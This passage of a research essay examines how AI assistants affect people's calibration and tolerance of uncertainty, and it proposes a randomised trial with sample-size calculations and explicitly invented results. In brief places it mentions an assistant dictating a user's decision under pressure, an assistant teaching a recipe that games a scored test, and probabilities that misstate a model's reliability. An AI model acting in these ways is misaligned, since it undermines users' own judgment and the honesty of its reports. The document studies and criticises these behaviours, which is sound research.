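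The AI in the workshop showed trainees which features went with which diagnosis, and the trainees then had to apply what they had learned to new scans. Liu's participants could type "answer?" and move on. An assistant that explains what each study measured and how strongly it bears on a claim would be more like the workshop's AI than one that reports a verdict. The comparison is imperfect because many disputed questions have no definite answer, whereas a scan has a definite diagnosis.

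People can also pick up an AI's level of confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted strangers' incomes, first alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, then alone again. Participants' own confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it in the final stage. The effect was weaker when they learned straight away whether each prediction was right. Adopting an AI's confidence without its accuracy usually leaves people worse off, but it can help someone who was overconfident.

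*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports such a case. Three hundred novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the correct answer after each of the first 100 images and an AI's prediction after each of the next 100, then judged a new set without help. The AI was right about 94% of the time, and each of three groups saw its predictions in a different form. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were usually below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

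Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The researchers measured calibration error as the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and it fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. They also fitted a line relating the two on the scale of log odds:

log odds of the actual frequency = α × log odds of the stated probability + β

A perfectly calibrated person has an α of 1 and a β of 0, and an α below 1 means stated probabilities are too extreme. Participants in this group were still overconfident at the end, but much less so, with α rising from 0.29 to 0.55. If we ignore β, which was small, cells that participants called 90% likely to be blasts were blasts about 65% of the time at the start and about 77% at the end.

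The participants had not learned which cells were hard to judge. They improved no more than the other groups at telling blasts from other cells, and an exploratory analysis suggested that they had mostly become less confident in all their answers. This worked because nearly everyone had been too sure, but tolerance for uncertainty requires people to be more doubtful about the harder cases. The test also came in the same session, so the new caution may have faded soon afterwards.

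Developers face a dilemma because the probabilities that taught people best misrepresented the model's reliability. The paper argues that an assistant should still disclose its real confidence and clearly label any version adjusted for teaching. The conflict may be milder on disputed questions, because an honest assistant has to display moderate confidence anyway when the evidence supports only 57%.

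### What students report about their habits

Surveys can cover months of ordinary use, unlike short experiments, but they don't establish cause and effect. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Students with greater trust in generative AI used it more routinely (standardised coefficient 0.64). Those who used it more routinely reported less reflection on their own understanding (−0.66), less critical thinking (−0.41) and less need to understand why things work (−0.21).

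Choudhuri and colleagues propose a cycle in which routine use weakens these habits and weaker habits lead to more use. But a single survey would give the same results if students who had never enjoyed reflecting were quicker to hand their work to an AI. The students also described their own habits, and a person who uses AI every day may feel less reflective without having become so. Some of the published figures also need checking, such as an estimate of −0.39 that lies outside its confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45.

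*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records of millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform rather than self-reports. It compares problems that are more susceptible to AI with those that are less so, and unsupervised work with supervised work. It finds that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The study did not assign students to use AI, so this conclusion depends on the comparisons being fair, but it agrees with the experiments.

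Choudhuri and colleagues also found that students who were more comfortable with uncertainty and with the risks of technology used AI more and, through that use, reported less reflection and critical thinking. Comfort with uncertainty may make people less inclined to check a doubtful answer, which is another reason not to treat it as a substitute for skill in handling uncertainty.

### Asking again for reassurance

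People who find uncertainty hard to bear may come to depend on an assistant because they can't stop asking about the evidence, even if they are able to weigh it themselves. In *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, Kırcaburun (2026) surveyed 677 adults who used generative AI several times a week. Those with greater intolerance of uncertainty reported more problematic use, meaning use that they struggled to control and that interfered with daily life. One item on the scale was "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI without success".

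Kırcaburun suggests that such people turn to AI because it offers quick relief from not knowing. But the survey did not ask why people used it. Heavy use could also make uncertainty harder to bear, or anxiety could increase both heavy use and difficulty with uncertainty. Kırcaburun's finding does not necessarily contradict Choudhuri and colleagues' finding that students at ease with uncertainty used AI more, because the studies measured different things. Kırcaburun measured uncontrolled use and distress at unforeseen events, while Choudhuri and colleagues measured frequency of use and comfort with new technology.

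Distrust may not keep anxious users away from an assistant, since a person who doubts its answer can ask it again. In Yu's survey, students who were intolerant of uncertainty tended to worry more about the reliability of AI output, but students who worried more were not consistently less inclined to use AI.

Cognitive behavioural therapists have long thought that repeatedly asking for reassurance helps keep anxiety going, particularly in obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety. A person notices a headache, fears a tumour and asks someone whether it could be serious. The answer brings relief, which makes them more likely to ask next time. But no answer can exclude every possibility, so the doubt returns. By asking, the person also misses the chance to learn that they could have tolerated the doubt, or that it would have faded without an answer. Treatment therefore often involves delaying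 the question or not asking it, and relatives learn to stop answering it. An assistant that answers at any hour, however often it is asked, removes the limits that other people's tiredness would normally set.

Repeated questions also add very little evidence. If the first answer is evidence against a tumour, the same answer from the same model an hour later has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the model would probably have repeated itself whether or not it was right. The repeated answer should hardly change the user's confidence, even if it makes them feel much better. Asking repeatedly can even bring the fear back by chance. Suppose an assistant's answers vary a little and one in 20 mentions a frightening possibility. A person who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), and will probably remember that one.

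A test of unaided judgment could miss this form of dependence. Someone might correctly estimate that the probability of a tumour is far below 1% and still be unable to go to bed without checking. For such a person, tolerating uncertainty means being able to accept the estimate without rechecking it.

A therapy chatbot could help by coaching users to wait and declining to reassure them repeatedly. But if users became less anxious while they had access to it, that would not by itself show that they tolerated uncertainty better, since reassurance also lowers anxiety. A lower score on the Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale some weeks after access ended would be better evidence, provided the users had not taken their questions to another assistant.

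## Designing a trial that separates learning from dependence

Researchers do not seem to have tested how well people who have used an assistant can later match their confidence to unfamiliar evidence without it. This section proposes a trial that would test this and illustrates it with invented results.

### Existing evaluations

The closest evaluation with real users concerns political opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models about either policy proposals or travel. It compared the models' influence with that of deliberative polls, its standard for good influence. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and holds small-group discussions before answering again. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after AI conversations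 as it had in earlier deliberative polls.

That is a sensible standard for questions of value, which have no correct answer. But the researchers recorded opinions only before and just after the conversation, and a shift in a group's average doesn't show whether anyone's confidence fits the evidence. The spread of opinions had shrunk in the polls but grew slightly after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

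Other evaluations cover more ground but involve no real users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 48,540 short conversations with language models playing teenagers and adults. Another model judged the conversations against 809 criteria. On criteria about leaving the thinking to the user, the assistants showed the desired behaviour in 52% of conversations and avoided the undesired behaviour in only 23%.

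One simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help weighing a stable job against an offer in another city. The model first suggested ways to compare them, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." Before a trial, researchers could use such conversations to check that an assistant meant to help people weigh evidence doesn't start telling them what to decide when pressed. These conversations would not show whether users learn. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can pass a test of supporting users' agency without making anyone more autonomous or less dependent, and that short simulated conversations cannot capture changes in belief or loss of skills.

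Simulated users are also poor substitutes for people in simpler decisions. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared them with people who read the start of an AI answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Even the best simulation's reliance rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6. The simulations used older open models, so newer ones may do better.

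*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative, too similar to one another and too positive in their feedback. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

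More realistic simulations would not settle whether people learn, because a language model has no skill that weakens over a month without practice. Researchers can instruct it to play someone who has forgotten half a lesson, but its answers will then reflect the researchers' assumption about how much people forget.

### Four groups

The proposed trial would randomly assign adults to four groups:

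- **Ordinary assistant:** a current model with no special instructions.
- **Weighing assistant:** the same model, instructed to ask for the user's own estimate first, present each study with its strengths and weaknesses, and ask which should count for more. Only then does it give its own estimate and explain any difference.
- **Unrelated conversation:** the same model, talking about travel for the same length of time.
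- **Static text:** the weighing assistant's evidence and explanations, edited into a text that takes equally long to read.

Comparing the weighing assistant with the unrelated conversation would show whether its users learned anything. Comparing it with the ordinary assistant would show whether the special instructions made a difference. Comparing it with the text would show whether the conversation added anything or a web page would work just as well.

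The two assistants should draw on the same evidence and use the same screen layout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching interfaces because researchers could otherwise mistake the effect of a better layout for the effect of better help. It also recommends measuring people's experience with AI before assigning them to groups, so that researchers can give each group a similar mix of experience.

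| When | What participants do | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Take a first test | None |
| Days 1, 4 and 8 | Spend 20 minutes with their assistant, text or unrelated conversation, then answer practice questions | Assistant or text, but none for the unrelated-conversation group |
| Day 8 | Answer new questions on the practised topics | None |
| Day 36 | Answer questions on new topics | None |

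Three sessions give people more chance to learn a skill, or to get used to relying on help, than one short conversation. The unrelated-conversation group answers the practice questions alone, with the same evidence as the other groups, so its members do all the work that people in those groups may leave to the assistant. If an assistant replaces useful practice, its users should later do worse than this group.

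### Questions and advice

Each test would have 24 questions, each with a short summary of the evidence. The evidence would settle eight questions and leave eight open, and studies would conflict on the other eight. For example, six large trials might agree that one fertiliser increases the yield of tomatoes, while the only evidence on another is a survey of twelve gardeners. For each fertiliser, participants would answer "yes", "no" or "the evidence doesn't settle this". The selective withholding index would measure how well they reserve the last answer for open questions.

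On questions with conflicting studies, participants would state a probability after reading each one, and could choose exactly 50%. Researchers should report who changed sides as well as how far the average moved. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, participants switched to the AI's side in 21% of cases and did not change their belief at all in 22%, and an average would hide both.

The researchers should rotate the topics to balance differences in difficulty, so that one person practises on gardening and later answers questions about teaching, while another does the reverse.

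After each unaided test, participants would answer eight more questions, each with a short answer labelled as AI advice. Half of this advice would be correct, because if it were all wrong, a person who rejected everything would look discerning. Incorrect advice would pick the wrong side of a settled question or give a confident verdict on an open one. The outcome would be how much more often people accept correct advice than incorrect advice. Everyone should see the same stored answers, as in most of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, so that differences between groups cannot come from differences in the advice.

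Participants would have to consent to some temporary deception and learn the truth at the end, as Jones and colleagues described in their instructions to the model. A month is a long time to leave someone with false medical information, so the incorrect advice should concern invented products.

### Fixing the warranted confidence

Researchers can calculate exactly how confident participants should be about invented cases. They might tell participants that half of all new fertilisers work, and that a certain kind of trial gives a favourable result for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, a favourable trial then multiplies the odds by 4. But a test of only invented cases would resemble a statistics exam, so about half of the conflicting-study questions should use real cases.

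For the real questions, the researchers could ask nine experts, some in the subject and some in judging studies. Each expert reads the same summary as the participants and independently gives a probability. The experts then read one another's anonymous reasons and may revise their answers. Suppose the final answers are 50, 55, 55, 60, 60, 65, 65, 70 and 80%. The median is 60%, and the middle half of the answers runs from 55% to 65%. A participant who answers within that range gets no penalty. One who says 90% is 25 points above the range, which gives a squared error of about 0.06.

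If the experts disagree widely, the researchers should first find out why. The question may be vague, in which case they can reword it. The experts may also have started from different assumptions about how often such treatments work, which the summary can state. If the middle half of their estimates still spans more than 20 points, the researchers should keep the question in the trial but leave it out of the main score. They should report the answers separately and count only those outside the experts' whole range as errors. Dropping every such question would limit the test to subjects on which experts agree easily, though people often ask assistants about more disputed ones.

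The same panel would classify questions as settled or open, and at least eight of the nine members should have to agree on each classification. Such agreement can be hard to get. When several experts reviewed the same conversations for Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, their agreement on four criteria ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect, and was lowest on whether an assistant had supported the user's learning. The panel should therefore finish before the trial starts, to leave time to replace questions and to prevent anyone from adjusting the answers to suit the results.

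### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a two-sided 5% test, the number of people in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Mahjabin and Baten reported an effect of 0.41 after two weeks. Detecting an effect that size would require about 94 people per group, but 0.41 is too optimistic for this trial because their questionnaire closely matched what the AI had taught. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also cites evidence that repeated studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. Assuming about half the reported effect, 0.20,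 is safer and requires about 392 people per group.

The trial has four main comparisons: the weighing assistant with each of the other three groups, and the ordinary assistant with the unrelated conversation. Testing each at 5% would make a false positive too likely. The simplest correction divides 5% by four, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.50 and the requirement to about 558.

Some participants will also drop out. Mahjabin and Baten lost 54 of 400 people (13.5%) in two weeks. A longer trial with three sessions should allow for at least 20%, which means recruiting 558 ÷ 0.8, or about 698 people per group.

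| Assumptions | People per group |
|---|---|
| Effect of 0.41, one comparison | 94 |
| Effect of 0.20, one comparison | 392 |
| Effect of 0.20, four comparisons | 558 |
| The same, with 20% dropout | 698 |
| The same, with a 0.5% test instead of 5% | 1,035 |

The last row uses the stricter threshold that the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI because early false positives can mislead a young field. This would bring the total to 4,140 people, about as many as Hewitt and colleagues recruited for a single session. The 5% threshold would require about 2,800. Adjusting for people's scores on the first test could reduce either figure without losing precision, by about a quarter if first and final scores correlated at 0.5.

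Even the larger trial could miss a small benefit of conversation over text. In one debunking experiment, a single written message had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. If the same ratio held here and the weighing assistant had an effect of 0.20, its advantage over the text would be only 0.042. Detecting that would take about 8,900 people per group, even with a single comparison, so the trial could detect only a much larger advantage.

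### Success, failure and dependence

The researchers should publish their criteria before recruiting anyone. The primary outcome would be the selective withholding index on day 36. If the index has a standard deviation of 0.30, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations is a difference of 0.06. That is about the change that would result if half the participants correctly left one more of the eight open questions unanswered and nothing changed on the settled ones. A smaller gain would hardly justify asking participants to attend three sessions.

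The weighing assistant would succeed if it met three conditions on day 36, compared with the unrelated conversation:

- Its users' index is at least 0.06 higher, and the confidence interval excludes zero.
- They choose "the evidence doesn't settle this" on settled questions at most 5 percentage points more often.
- Their average error on questions with conflicting studies is no larger.

It would fail if the whole confidence interval for the difference in the index lay below 0.06, since the data would then rule out a gain large enough to matter. Any other result would be inconclusive. Claiming that the weighing assistant is better than an ordinary one would also require its users to score significantly higher on the index than the ordinary assistant's users.

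Dependence would mean that an assistant's users do better than the unrelated-conversation group when they have help and worse when they don't, with the confidence intervals for both differences excluding zero. A loss on day 36 would be more serious than one found only on day 8, which might be a brief difficulty in switching back to working alone. These criteria should apply to both assistants.

People can also depend on an assistant even if their judgment hasn't gotten worse. To test for this, the trial could let participants pay two cents from their earnings, after the last unaided test, to have an assistant check any answer. Paying to check a doubtful answer is reasonable, but if one group paid much more often than the others to check answers that were already right, its members would be relying on reassurance they didn't need.

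### Three invented assistants

The table shows how three assistants might perform against the unrelated-conversation group. All results except the first column of figures come from the unaided test on day 36. The last column is the average squared distance from the warranted confidence, so lower is better.

| Group | Index during practice | "Doesn't settle this", open questions | "Doesn't settle this", settled questions | Index on day 36 | Error on conflicting studies |
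|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation | 0.20 | 40% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| Assistant that helps only while present | 0.60 | 39% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.060 |
| Assistant that makes users doubt everything | 0.20 | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| Assistant that teaches users to tell open questions from settled ones | 0.45 | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.045 |

The assistant that helps only while people are using it would rank first in a study that stopped after the practice questions. A month later, its users do no better than people who chatted about travel. With 558 people per group, the difference is −0.01, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.03. The assistant fails because the interval excludes a gain of 0.06, but it does not meet the definition of dependence because the interval includes zero. If its users had scored 0.12 on day 36, the interval would have run from about −0.12 to −0.04,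 and the result would have met that definition.

The assistant that makes users doubt everything would look very successful if the trial counted only expressions of doubt. Its users say that the evidence doesn't settle the matter on 60% of these questions, twice as often as the comparison group. But the increase is the same on settled and open questions, so their index is unchanged. Their error on conflicting studies is larger, because many of them answer 50% even when one study is much stronger than the other. With AI advice, they would probably reject more of both the incorrect and the correct answers.

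Only the assistant that teaches the distinction succeeds. Its users score lower during practice than users of the assistant that helps only while present, perhaps because they have to make their own estimates first. On day 36, their index is 0.10 higher than the comparison group's (interval about 0.06 to 0.14). They are no more hesitant on settled questions, and their confidence fits conflicting studies better.

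### What could go wrong

Participants might use another AI during the unaided tests. This could reverse the result, because people who had become dependent on an assistant would be the most likely to open one, and their high scores would look like learning. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants consulted other sources. Researchers can block copying, log when someone leaves the page and use invented products that no search will find, but a participant can still photograph the screen and ask an assistant on their phone.

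The best protection is to supervise the final test, in person or by video. Supervising a random 15% of participants would be cheaper, but with only about 84 supervised people per group, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. Written answers are especially easy to hand over to an AI, which is another reason to have participants choose options and state probabilities. That format also avoids the difficulty of scoring written answers. Marcoccia and colleagues planned to check their coding of "I don't know" answers with two language models, but both were unreliable.

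Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen warn that people who take part in many online studies can be sensitive to such expectations. The selective withholding index gives some protection, because even someone who guesses the aim must still work out which questions are open, which is the skill the trial measures. Questionnaires on humility or intolerance of uncertainty lack this protection, so they should come after the scored questions and not affect the trial's conclusion.

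An assistant can teach to a scored test just as it can to a questionnaire. If every lesson and test question presents two short study summaries, participants may learn a recipe, such as answering "about 60%" whenever the summaries disagree. The people who write the assistant's instructions should therefore not see the test questions. The day-36 test should also present evidence in a different form than the lessons did, such as a news article or an argument between two friends.

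Providers often update their models, so people who join in the second month might use a different assistant from those who joined in the first. Researchers can request a fixed version, or run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where nobody else can change it. They should also recruit for all four groups in the same weeks and keep every conversation. The results will apply to one model with one set of instructions. Newer models will be available by the time the researchers publish, and each would need at least a smaller trial of its own.

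Participants will also keep using AI in daily life during the four weeks before the last test, so the trial would measure what three sessions add to their usual AI use. It could not compare people who use AI with people who never do, though researchers should ask how much each participant used it.

Volunteers may differ from ordinary users in ways researchers don't expect. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen recruited English speakers online and were surprised that 70% of their participants lived in Sub-Saharan Africa. About 87% had at least a bachelor's degree. Quotas for country, age and education would help. Researchers also need to check for people who take part twice. Marcoccia and colleagues removed 19 duplicates from the 831 responses in one experiment.

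Quotas can't remove the effect of payment, which may keep people in sessions that they would abandon at home. Dropout during the trial would be an early warning that people may not want to use the assistant. It could also bias the results. If 30% of the weighing group left but only 15% of the unrelated-conversation group did, those who remained in the weighing group might be unusually patient, which would make the assistant look more effective than it was. Following up people who quit the sessions, and counting them in their original group, would reduce this bias. But to find out whether people would choose to use such an assistant, researchers would have to offer it to consenting users of an existing product, without paying them to continue.
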